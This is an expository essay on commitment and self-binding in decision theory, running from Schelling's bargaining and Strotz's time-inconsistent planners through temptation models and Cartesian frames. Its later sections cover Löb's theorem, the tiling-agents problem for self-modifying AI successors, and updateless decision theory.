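The matrix is the sum, in Garrabrant's sense, of the driver without a wheel and the driver who still has one. If the other driver cannot see the wheel being thrown away, the two middle columns are spurious. Without them, the first and third rows are identical and the frame reduces to ordinary Chicken. Throwing away the wheel beats going straight with the wheel in only one column, where the other driver swerves because the wheel is gone.

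### Bets, letters and threats

In Schelling's main example, a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 including the forfeit, so he would rather go without the house. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling writes that in bargaining "weakness is often strength." He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory, but not the book itself.

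Unlike the driver, the buyer can still break his promise by paying $19,000 and losing the bet. His frame after the bet still has a row for paying $19,000, but the world in that row now includes the forfeit. The row is irrelevant only because of his preferences, which frames don't include. Schelling's notion of commitment therefore covers penalties as well as the removal of options.

The bet is useless if the seller doesn't know about it, and it may fail if he can reach the third party. He can then offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. If buyer and seller bargain by letter, each may also sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. If their prices are incompatible, they lose the sale, just as two drivers who both throw away their steering wheels get 0. A bargainer who can't receive messages has an advantage here,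 provided the other side knows it, because he can't learn of a rival commitment that would deter him from making his own.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling describes commitment as equivalent to moving first, whereas a threat is a commitment to a response. Suppose one player chooses I or II and a second player then replies. After I, the second player's better reply gives him 1 and the first player 2, while his worse reply gives both 0. After II, his better reply gives him more than 1 and the first player only 1. Without a commitment from the second player, the first player chooses I. If the second player can commit himself to answering I with the worse reply, the first player chooses II. In a frame, this threat is a single row, "the worse reply after I, the better one after II". An agent has this row only if it can observe the first player's move.

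Groups need commitments of this kind to use their joint options. Schelling imagines one robber with six bullets who holds up twenty men. Together they can overpower him, but six of them may die, and nobody wants to go first. If fourteen can force the other six to advance, the threat becomes believable, the robber surrenders, and even those six gain from having no choice. "Rush the robber" was always a row in the group's frame, but the men can use it only once some of them can bind the rest.

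### Plans that a person will not keep

Strotz asked whether someone who makes the best plan by today's standards will still follow it later if everything turns out as she expected. His answer depends on how she *discounts*, or how much less weight she gives to a benefit because it is further in the future. He assumed that this weight depends on how far the benefit is from the present, so the weight she gives to a benefit on a fixed date changes as that date approaches.

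A simple version, which later economists call *present bias*, gives full weight to benefits today and weight β to benefits on any later day. Let β = 0.5, and let a person choose between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after:

| | 10 tomorrow | 15 the day after |
|---|---|---|
| value today | 5 | 7.5 |
| value tomorrow | 10 | 7.5 |

Today she prefers to wait for the 15. Tomorrow the 10 will be immediate and the 15 will still be a day away, so she will prefer the 10. Her preference changes even though she learns nothing new and her circumstances stay the same.

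Strotz proved that plans stay consistent only if each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor k. With such weights, an agent choosing between 10 tomorrow and 15 the day after compares 10k with 15k² today, and 10 with 15k tomorrow. Dividing the first pair by k gives the second, so the ranking cannot change. Any other pattern of discounting can produce reversals, which economists call *dynamic inconsistency*. According to Shefrin (2025), the term also covers people who plan to accept certain risks tomorrow and change their minds as events unfold.

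If she can rule out taking the 10, she gets something worth 7.5 by today's standards instead of something worth 5, so she would give up as much as 2.5 today for a way to do it. The result about deletion assumes that an agent values the options and chooses among them using the same preferences. It does not apply here, because she values the options by today's preferences but will choose by tomorrow's. Deleting an option that her later self would have taken can therefore help her earlier self.

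Strotz saw many such purchases. People joined Christmas savings clubs that paid poor interest, and he had his nine-month salary spread over twelve months although he could have used the interest. The United States Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which he thought attracted men who wanted the security of army life, but not yet.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

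A *naive* chooser does not foresee the reversal. She makes the best plan by today's standards and assumes she will follow it. Strotz's "spendthrift" is an example. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do. She binds herself if she can, which Strotz called precommitment, and otherwise picks the best plan that she will actually carry out, which he called consistent planning. The philosopher Edward McClennen later defended a third type, the *resolute* chooser, who adopts a plan and carries it out without any external device, even though she would choose differently if she started afresh.

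To separate the three, let the person also have the option of taking 6 today, which ends the matter.

| | today | tomorrow | value by today's standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | waits for the 15 | takes the 10 | 5 |
| sophisticated, unable to bind herself | takes the 6 | | 6 |
| sophisticated, able to bind herself | rules out the 10 | | 7.5 |
| resolute | waits for the 15 | keeps waiting | 7.5 |

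The naive chooser refuses the 6 because she plans to wait for the 15, but she will not wait that long. The sophisticated chooser without a device takes the 6 because she knows that refusing it would get her only the 10. The resolute chooser gets the full 15 without a device.

Resolution can even benefit the later self. If today's self takes the 6, tomorrow's self gets nothing. If today's self can trust her to wait, she gets the 15, which is worth 7.5 to her. Both selves therefore do better under resolute choice than under consistent planning. But if today's self passes up the 6, tomorrow's self can take the 10, which she prefers to the 15. Strotz held that it is not rational to keep to a plan merely because it was once the best. McClennen held that a rational person can assess plans as wholes and treat having adopted one as a reason to carry it out. They disagree about whether a good reason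 to have been someone who waits is also a reason to wait now.

It is also unclear whose standards we should use to judge these choices. The naive chooser ends up with 10 and the sophisticated one with 6, so anyone who ignores delay will think foresight made things worse. Strotz concluded that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family whose eldest brother divides the income of an estate, knowing that he will die within the year and the next brother will take over. The eldest can set up a trust that his successors can't revoke, or favour those he likes while he still can.

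### One agent for each decision

Game theorists formalize this division. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that von Neumann first described games as sequences of moves and then reduced them to a single stage, the *normal form*, in which all players choose complete strategies at once. The four-column matrix for Chicken is in normal form.

The reduction to that matrix hides a problem with one of its equilibria, in which the second driver's policy is never to swerve and the first driver keeps her wheel and swerves. Given her choice, he gets 4 and cannot do better. Given his policy, she gets 1, and either of her other options would give her 0. But if she threw away the wheel, he would not follow this policy, because swerving would give him 1 and going straight would give him 0.

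In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) wanted to exclude equilibria that depend on unreasonable behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches. He observed that the normal form doesn't contain enough information to identify them all, and introduced an *agent normal form*, which assigns a separate agent to each point at which a player may have to decide. A player's agents share that player's payoffs, but each controls only one decision and takes the others as given. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) call the corresponding idea, in which each decision is best given the rest, "agent equilibrium" and credit it to Strotz, whose agents also differ in their preferences.

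The person who can take 6, 10 or 15 has two decision points. If we record only which reward she gets, the frame of her present self is:

| | later self would take the 10 | later self would wait |
|---|---|---|
| take the 6 | 6 | 6 |
| wait | 10 | 15 |

The frame of her whole life combines the two decisions and has a single column:

| | z |
|---|---|
| take the 6 | 6 |
| wait, then take the 10 | 10 |
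| wait, then keep waiting | 15 |

These two frames satisfy the externalizing definition of a multiplicative subagent. X contains today's decision, Y contains tomorrow's, and Z has one element because nobody else is involved. The present self is a member of the team that makes up her life, and her later self is part of her environment, as a teammate would be. Her whole life, treated as one agent, can guarantee the 15, but her present self can only guarantee the 6, or that the reward will be either 10 or 15.

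A commitment device gives the present self a third row, (15, 15), so she can now guarantee the 15. The frame of her whole life does not change, up to duplicates, because it already had a row for the 15. The device only lets her present self make a choice that her later self would otherwise have made.

This differs from the earlier picture of a promise, in which the person who promises is an additive subagent of her earlier self. That picture correctly describes what the whole life loses by a promise. But it gives the earlier self every policy for the future as a row, so she already controls what she will do later and would have no need to bind anyone.

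Splitting a player into agents can also go too far. Blume and Meier (2019) discuss a game in which a player either keeps a move for herself or hands it to someone else. Whoever makes the move picks 1 for both of them or 0 for both. The player has no conflict with her later self, and by keeping the move and choosing well she can guarantee a payoff of 1. But the agent who makes only her first decision has this frame:

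| | both would choose well | only the other player would | only her later self would | neither would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hand over the move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| keep it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neither row is at least as good as the other in every column. Selten's perfect equilibrium allows every agent a tiny probability of making a mistake, and if her later self is slightly more prone to error than the other player, handing over the move is the better choice. So the agent normal form has an equilibrium in which she lets the other player move because she trusts her later self less. That makes sense if she cannot affect her later choices, but it is odd if she can settle them simply by making up her mind.

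### Time in Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's theory allows both descriptions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* does not assume that an agent is an object that persists over time, so one has to choose what counts as the agent at each moment. In the last post of the series, Garrabrant gets the agent from a time T onwards by externalising the history up to T.

For the person with the three rewards, let T be the moment after today's decision. External then gives

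| | she took the 6 | she waited |
|---|---|---|
| take the 10 if it is there | 6 | 10 |
| keep waiting | 6 | 15 |

This is her later self, for whom the earlier decision is part of the environment. Before T, the agent is the original single-column frame, which still includes both decisions.

When there are more decisions, each agent in Garrabrant's sequence makes every decision from its starting time to the end, so none of them is a single moment of the person's life. Garrabrant considers these continuing agents more natural, but he also shows how to recover the single-moment agents. Each agent in the sequence has a sister in the one before it, which makes only the decision between their two starting times. In the example, the sister of the later self is the two-column frame of the present self. Selten's agents therefore correspond to the sisters, and Garrabrant's preferred sequence contains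 the agents that remain after each sister has acted.

The choice between these descriptions matters for Strotz's problem. The naive chooser uses the single-column frame and assumes she can "wait, then keep waiting". The sophisticated chooser uses the two-column frame. The resolute chooser can rightly use the single-column frame because her later self will do what she has planned. The frames don't determine which kind of chooser a person is.

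In a comment, Garrabrant suggests another way to define time, though only as a direction for further work. One could list every pair of partitions of the possible worlds for which the agent has a subagent that can choose which part of the first comes about while observing which part of the second does. Subagents would have to trade finer choices against finer observations, and he thinks the boundary of what is possible looks a lot like time.

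### Wanting a smaller menu

In Strotz's account, people wish to bind themselves because their preferences change. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that economists had discussed inconsistency and precommitment without addressing self-control itself. Someone who resists a temptation doesn't give in as Strotz's later self would, but she may still wish the temptation had not been there.

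Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, model this without dividing the person into selves. In the morning she chooses a menu, for example by choosing a restaurant, and at lunchtime she chooses a meal from it. Her preferences are over menus. Each meal x has a *commitment utility* u(x), which is what it is worth if nothing else is on the menu, and a *temptation utility* v(x), which measures the craving for it. The value of a menu M is

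U(M) = max(u + v) − max v,

where both maxima range over the meals in M. At lunchtime she picks the meal with the highest u + v. The difference between the highest v on the menu and the v of the meal she picks is the cost of self-control.

Let a salad have u = 5 and v = 0, and a burger u = 2 and v = 2.

| menu | highest u + v | highest v | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| salad and burger | 5 | 2 | 3 |
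| burger | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With both on the menu, she eats the salad, but resisting the burger lowers the menu's value to her by 2. She would rather have a menu without the burger, although she does not expect to order it. If the burger's v rises above 3, its u + v exceeds that of the salad and she orders the burger. The menu with both is then worth 2, the same as the burger alone.

Such preferences satisfy *set betweenness*, which means that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then the combined menu A ∪ B is no better than A and no worse than B. This follows from the formula because the highest u + v in the combined menu comes from A or B, and so does the highest v. If both come from the same menu, the combined menu has that menu's value. If the highest u + v comes from A and the highest v from B, the combined menu is worth no more than A, whose highest v is no higher, and no less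 than B, whose highest u + v is no higher. If the sources are reversed, the same reasoning shows that the combined menu is worth at least as much as A and no more than B. Since A is at least as good as B, all three values must then be equal. Gul and Pesendorfer also prove a converse, that any complete, transitive and continuous preference satisfying set betweenness and a version of the usual independence axiom can be represented by a formula of this kind.

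Deletion also helps here because the salad is worth 5 by itself but 3 beside a burger. The general result assumes that an option's value depends only on the worlds it leads to. To keep that assumption, we have to define the worlds by the menu as well as the meal. Gul and Pesendorfer similarly extend the preferences to pairs of a menu and a choice from it. The morning frame then has one column with three worlds, "salad from the salad menu", "salad from the full menu" and "burger from the full menu", worth 5, 3 and 2. Her best row is choosing the vegetarian restaurant, just as the driver's is throwing away the wheel.

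At lunchtime, the diner who can order only a salad and the diner who has the full menu are both additive subagents of the person in the morning. But the salad-only diner is no longer a subagent of the full-menu diner, who cannot reach the world of eating a salad without a burger on the menu. Whether a smaller menu makes a weaker agent therefore depends on whether the description of each world includes the temptation.

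Gul and Pesendorfer's diner is also easier to advise than Strotz's. Removing an option in Strotz's model helps one self but harms another, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences throughout, so removing the burger simply makes her better off. If the diner always gives in to temptation, the two models predict the same behaviour and differ only on whether the benefit is unambiguous.

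Set betweenness excludes some ordinary temptations. Suppose that the diner craves a burger on half of all days and cake on the other half, with v = 2 for whichever she craves and 0 for the other. Cake, like the burger, has u = 2. A menu of salad and burger is worth 4 on average, because resisting temptation lowers its value by 2 on only half of all days. The same is true of a menu of salad and cake. A menu with all three is worth 3, because something tempts her every day, so it is worse than either smaller menu. Gul and Pesendorfer mention random temptation but set it aside to stay close to the standard model. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that set betweenness rules out plausible forms of temptation. They replace it with two other axioms, one of which they call "desire for commitment".

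Work on ranking menus began with the opposite concern, why people would want to keep their options open. In David Kreps's 1979 work, from which Gul and Pesendorfer take the set-up, people value flexibility because they do not yet know what they will want. Suppose salad is worth 5 on hot days and 1 on cold ones, soup is worth 1 on hot days and 5 on cold ones, and both kinds of day are equally likely. A menu with only one of them is worth 3 on average, and a menu with both is worth 5. For Kreps, a larger menu is never worse, because ignoring the added options does no harm.

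Strotz thought that uncertainty of this kind, about both future tastes and future opportunities, explains why people do not bind themselves more often. If the diner's salad is fresh with probability p, and a stale salad has u = 0, then the salad-only menu is worth 5p. The full menu, which includes the burger, is worth 3 when the salad is fresh and 2 when it is stale, or 2 + p on average. She should therefore rule out the burger only if p is greater than 1/2.

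## Which successors an agent can endorse

The diner who avoids a menu with a burger on it knows what she might do at lunchtime, but an agent that builds a cleverer agent to act in its place, or rewrites its own program to become one, can't predict its successor in this way. If it could work out every choice its successor would make, it would already be as clever as the successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Vingean principle*, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) conclude that an agent has to judge such a successor abstractly, from its design, which they call *Vingean reflection*.

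The LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess program Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win. In the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares object that expected utility maximisation, the usual model of a rational agent, leaves no room for such beliefs. An agent that calculates the expected utility of handing over to a successor must already know what the successor would do in each case. Formal proofs can establish something about all of a successor's actions without listing them, so Fallenstein and Soares study agents that rely on proofs, although they doubt that real agents would rely on proofs alone.

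Unlike Strotz's later selves, the successor here wants exactly what its parent wants, so the parent has to worry only about how the successor reasons and decides. Abram Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe this as the *tiling agents problem*, in which an agent tries to make sure that its future selves will serve its goals. The name suggests a design that can repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles across a floor.

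### Löb's theorem and the identical successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the main difficulty in 2013. Suppose an agent controls a reservoir's sluices, and its goal G is that the reservoir never overflows. It takes an action only if it has proved, in some formal theory T, that the action secures G. Tonight it will hand control to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The parent cannot foresee tomorrow's weather or how the successor will respond to it, but it can try a general argument: the successor will take only actions it has proved in T to secure G, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever the successor does will secure G.

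The parent can check the first premise by reading the successor's program. The second causes the trouble, because the parent also acts only on proofs in T and must therefore prove it in T. Let □φ mean that T proves φ. For every statement φ of the form "action x in situation s secures G", the parent needs a proof of

□φ → φ.

*Löb's theorem* is that if a theory T includes basic arithmetic and has axioms a computer could list, then T proves φ whenever it proves □φ → φ. So the parent can have the premise only if T already proves that every action in every situation secures G, including shutting all the sluices in a flood, and no useful theory proves that. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

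The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Adding "not φ" to T then gives a consistent theory. This larger theory proves "not φ", so it also proves "not □φ", which means that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the consistency of T together with "not φ". The larger theory therefore proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

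*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same obstacle in a less strict design. The agent has a default policy, such as doing nothing, and departs from it only if it can prove that another action has at least as high an expected utility. To approve a successor of the same design by the general argument, the agent would have to prove in T that the successor's default is the worst of all possible policies. The agent can't avoid this problem by leaving its program unchanged, because its later self is then a successor with the same T.

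The problem also arises outside mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies Löb's theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy. In the logic S5, for example, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that this is so. The logic becomes inconsistent if it admits sentences that refer to what the agent knows about those same sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

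### Trust that runs out

The parent can prove that a weaker theory is reliable. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and form each Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the axioms □φ → φ, where □ now means "Tₙ proves". An agent that uses T₇ can endorse a successor that uses T₆, because the axioms of T₇ let it infer that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can endorse one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

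Each generation is weaker than the one before because it can prove less. The agent with T₆ can move the same sluices to the same effect as its parent, so the two have the same frame. But it can no longer justify some of its options, and it may leave a sluice shut because it lacks a proof that its parent would have found. A promise weakens an agent differently. The additive subagent that results has fewer options but can reason as well as before, so a driver who has ruled out the country road can still prove that it was the best one.

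One could make the two kinds of weakness coincide by deleting every option that an agent cannot justify. T₇ proves everything that T₆ proves, so the successor would then be an additive subagent of its parent. But the remaining options would depend on the agent's goal and on what it can prove, and frames contain neither.

Fallenstein and Soares use the *procrastination paradox* to show what would follow from adding the missing premise to T. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. Each minute it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice a minute later with the same program. It reasons that its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed. It trusts that proof, so it concludes waiting is safe. Every later self reaches the same conclusion, and nobody ever presses the button.

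An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button. The same obstacle keeps it from endorsing good successors and from putting things off for ever. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a fix for this obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### What the repairs cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's own repairs include *parametric polymorphism*, which hides the countdown inside a single theory. In a simplified form, every generation uses the same axioms, which contain a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. If κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, the axioms let an agent conclude that the statement holds for κ − 1.

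Suppose each agent acts only on a proof that the reservoir will not overflow for κ days. If the successor has such a proof tomorrow, the parent can conclude that the reservoir will be safe for κ − 1 days from then. Adding today gives the κ days that the parent's own rule requires. The axioms are safe to use because they hold trivially when κ is 0, and if they are true for one value of κ, they are also true for the next. The theory cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, since it would then prove its own consistency. This also prevents procrastination, because an agent that wants the button pressed within κ minutes cannot justify waiting when, for all it can prove, κ is 0. The drawback is that the agent must state its goals in terms of a horizon whose length it can never establish.

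Fallenstein and Soares describe an infinite sequence of true theories in which the index goes up instead of down. Each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is reliable, so the rewrites can continue forever. Löb's theorem does not apply because no theory has to prove its own reliability. But Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ reliable only for claims that some property holds at every time, where a computer could check the property at each time. This includes "The reservoir has not overflowed by day t, for every t" but not "Someone will press the button one day", which no finite wait could refute.

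Comparisons of expected utility can also fit this form. Suppose the agent's reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and it discounts later steps so that the total is finite. The agent can compare an action with the default by choosing a finite cut-off time for each. It adds up each option's expected discounted rewards to its cut-off, then credits the action, but not the default, with the highest possible reward at every later step. The action is at least as good as the default exactly when it passes this comparison for every pair of cut-offs. If the rewards and discounts are computable, each comparison is a finite calculation.

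In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, Nik Weaver proposes that the second agent should only think, while the first keeps the power to act. The first agent then has to accept only particular conclusions, rather than give the second general permission to act. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean that it cannot change some parts of its program. The proposal works only for agents that can have a permanent supervisor, so it does not cover a successor that replaces its parent entirely.

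Engineers may prefer that trade-off. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues that one can establish properties of a program that rewrites itself if every modification has to carry a proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls this a "proof-carrying gate" and finds it in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. A commenter on Demski's post *seeking collaborators* doubts that the Löbian obstacle deserves so much effort, and would rather assume that the top level of the learning algorithm is fixed and let everything below it grow powerful. Whether this is enough depends on whether the system will ever need to change the part that does the checking.

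Löb's theorem concerns proofs, so another approach is to have agents use probabilities instead. Paul Christiano and others constructed a system in which an agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, the procrastination paradox recurs in that system in almost the same form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) add in *Understanding Trust* that no computer could feasibly run the system. Their own theorems also use probabilities, but they concern how a successor decides rather than what it can prove.

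### A causal decision theorist rewrites itself

In *Newcomb's problem*, a person can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both.

| | predictor expected one box | predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
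| take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

*Causal decision theory* ranks options by what they would cause. Her choice cannot change what is already in the box, and taking both gives her 1,000 more in each column, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

Now let the agent be a program that can rewrite itself before it reaches the boxes. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and will examine the program after the change. The rewriting then helps to cause the prediction. If instead the predictor has already examined the program, the change comes too late to affect the closed box, which contains the million with some probability p. The expected payoffs, as the agent calculates them when it decides whether to rewrite itself, are:

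| | prediction after the change | prediction before the change |
|---|---|---|
| successor takes one box | 990,000 | 1,000,000p |
| successor takes both | 11,000 | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |

By its own standard, a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem should make a successor that takes one box if the prediction comes after the change and the predictor is more than 50.05 per cent accurate. If the prediction came before the change, the successor should take both boxes.

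The agent may face both cases at once. Suppose one predictor examines the agent on Sunday, the agent rewrites itself on Monday, and another predictor examines the successor on Tuesday. The best successor takes both of the Sunday predictor's boxes but only one of the Tuesday predictor's, even though the two games differ only in when the predictor examines the agent. If both predictors are perfect and the Sunday predictor foresaw the rewriting, this successor collects 1,001,000 in total, whereas an agent that had always been disposed to take one box would have collected 2,000,000.

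The gain on Tuesday comes only from someone else's response, as with the discarded steering wheel in Chicken. By itself, losing the option to take both boxes leaves the successor 1,000 worse off in each column. When nobody can respond, as on Sunday, the commitment has no value to a causal decision theorist. A resolute chooser would not need to be rewritten on Tuesday if the predictor could recognise her resolve.

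Timing matters in a similar way when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that reasons causally will defect, because it holds the copy's move fixed while varying its own, although the two must make the same move. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, so an agent that expects to be copied should first rewrite itself to cooperate. Once the copy exists, rewriting itself changes only one of the two players, and by causal reasoning, defecting again gains it 1 more whatever the other does.

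Demski and colleagues consider a decision theory in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another, and cite Newcomb's problem as a case where causal decision theory fails this test. A causal decision theorist can reply that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational, as Schelling's bargainers in effect do, and that this does not make the later act rational. The reply would be stronger if the predictor rewarded a particular way of thinking, but any agent that would make the rewarded choice gets the million, however it reasons.

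An agent that follows causal decision theory at noon on Monday chooses a successor that takes one box if the prediction is made on Tuesday and both if it was made on Sunday. That successor has no reason to rewrite itself again, because it judges each later choice by what a decision at noon on Monday could have caused, and no later change can improve on it by that standard. The instability of causal decision theory is therefore not an argument for always taking one box. Stability rules out the theory in its original form, but more than one other theory is stable.

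### Theorems about trust

*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, takes one box in both games. An agent that follows it does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. Demski and colleagues explain it with a problem called *counterfactual mugging*, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the updateless agent pays even after seeing heads. An agent that reasons from what it has seen refuses, because paying now only loses $10. The updateless agent keeps to its policy without the commitment device that other agents would need, and it presumably has no wish to rewrite itself.

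Demski and colleagues try to prove this. In their terms, one agent *trusts* another if, given the chance to modify the other agent, it does not prefer to do so. Unlike Garrabrant's relation, which concerns options, trust concerns preferences, and an agent can trust a successor that has many more options than it does. They consider two versions of Dai's theory. A UDT 1.1 agent chooses a whole policy, with a response to every possible observation. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses one response at a time, but still by the expected utility it would have assigned to that response before the observation.

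Their theorem that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself needs one assumption, *Policy Fairness*, which means that a policy's utility depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. For example, a robot that would rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to use the iron and then act as the rewired robot would. Policy Fairness makes the two policies equally good, so self-modification is never strictly better. The proof is sound but reveals little about trust, because UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, and no earlier agent has to rely on a later one whose choices it cannot foresee.

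UDT 1.0 does have to rely on its other choices, and this can lead it to choose the worse option. Suppose someone asks a UDT 1.0 agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice in between. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it knows which time it is and thinks it presses red the other time with probability q, then green has an expected value of $10(1 − q) and red $5q. It therefore presses red whenever q exceeds 2/3, and would then have reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

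One way to exclude such traps is to assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good on its own. Together with Policy Fairness, this assumption implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because it assumes that the agent thinks well of its own decisions and doesn't explain why it should.

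Their main theorem reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions:

| assumption | content |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force a further modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Modifying itself is worth as much to the agent as pretending to, given that it would make the forced response anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Knowing only that its other response will come from the best pair of responses, the agent expects at least the value of that pair. |
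| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that its best response to the other observation, considered alone, also belongs to the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0. |

Suppose the robot considers rewiring itself today to force a certain response tomorrow. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that this is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself and then making that response. The best pair of responses for the two days, without rewiring today, is worth at least as much. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that the robot expects at least that value if tomorrow's response comes from the best pair, even if it does not know which response that is. Action Coordination implies that its ordinary procedure will pick this response, and the robot knows it will follow this procedure. So some action today without rewiring is at least as good as rewiring.

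This is much closer to Vingean reflection. The robot relies on a fact about how it will decide, so it does not need to predict the decision. But Demski and colleagues acknowledge that Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, which almost violates the Vingean principle. Deep Blue's programmers believed that it would try to win, and did not need to know how well it would do. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues present all of these results as mathematical sketches.

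*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by letting the agent's estimate fall short by up to ε. The same proof then shows that no self-modification is better than the alternatives by more than ε, because the error does not grow in the remaining steps. Trust becomes complete only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, uniformly across all the responses the agent could modify.

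A harder problem is that an updateless agent with limited computing power starts with almost arbitrary beliefs about mathematics and about its own program, so what it would have committed to at the outset may be foolish. Demski and colleagues want it to use what it learns later whenever that is to its advantage. Their example is counterfactual mugging with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely and the agent sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. So the agent should update on exactly the evidence that the predictor takes as given. Demski and colleagues have conjectures about how to extend this to what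 an agent learns by thinking, but no theorem yet, partly because it is unclear what would count as an observation.

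## Subagents with preferences of their own

A successor can want exactly what its parent wants, but the members of a family or a committee usually want different things. If such a group is an agent in its own right, its preferences must somehow depend on theirs. John Harsanyi published the standard account in 1955. His theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes and has three conditions:

- Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility.
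- The group also ranks them by expected utility, using the same probabilities.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions,

U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ,

apart from a constant that affects no choice. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some member does and nobody objects, the weights can all be positive.

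A group of two members shows why. Under the third condition, the group's valuation of a lottery can depend only on the members' expected utilities for it, so we can treat each lottery as a point (x, y). An even chance of two lotteries is worth the average of the two, both to each member and to the group. The group's valuation of the midpoint between two points is therefore the average of its valuations of those points. Uneven chances give weighted averages in the same way, and any function with this property is a weighted sum of x and y plus a constant. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so the members still have to bargain over them.

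### Two members who both want the cake

Richard Ngo, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued in 2025 that a weighted sum gives a group too few ways to respect its members' interests. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's utilities each equal the share of a cake that they get. If Alice gets x, the pair's utility is

wx + (1 − w)(1 − x).

If w is above 1/2, Alice gets the whole cake, and if it is below 1/2, Bob does. If w is 1/2, the pair is indifferent between all divisions, and a tiny incentive can decide which one they choose. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for the cake, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its results, because the toss is worth the average of the two. The loser would also have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

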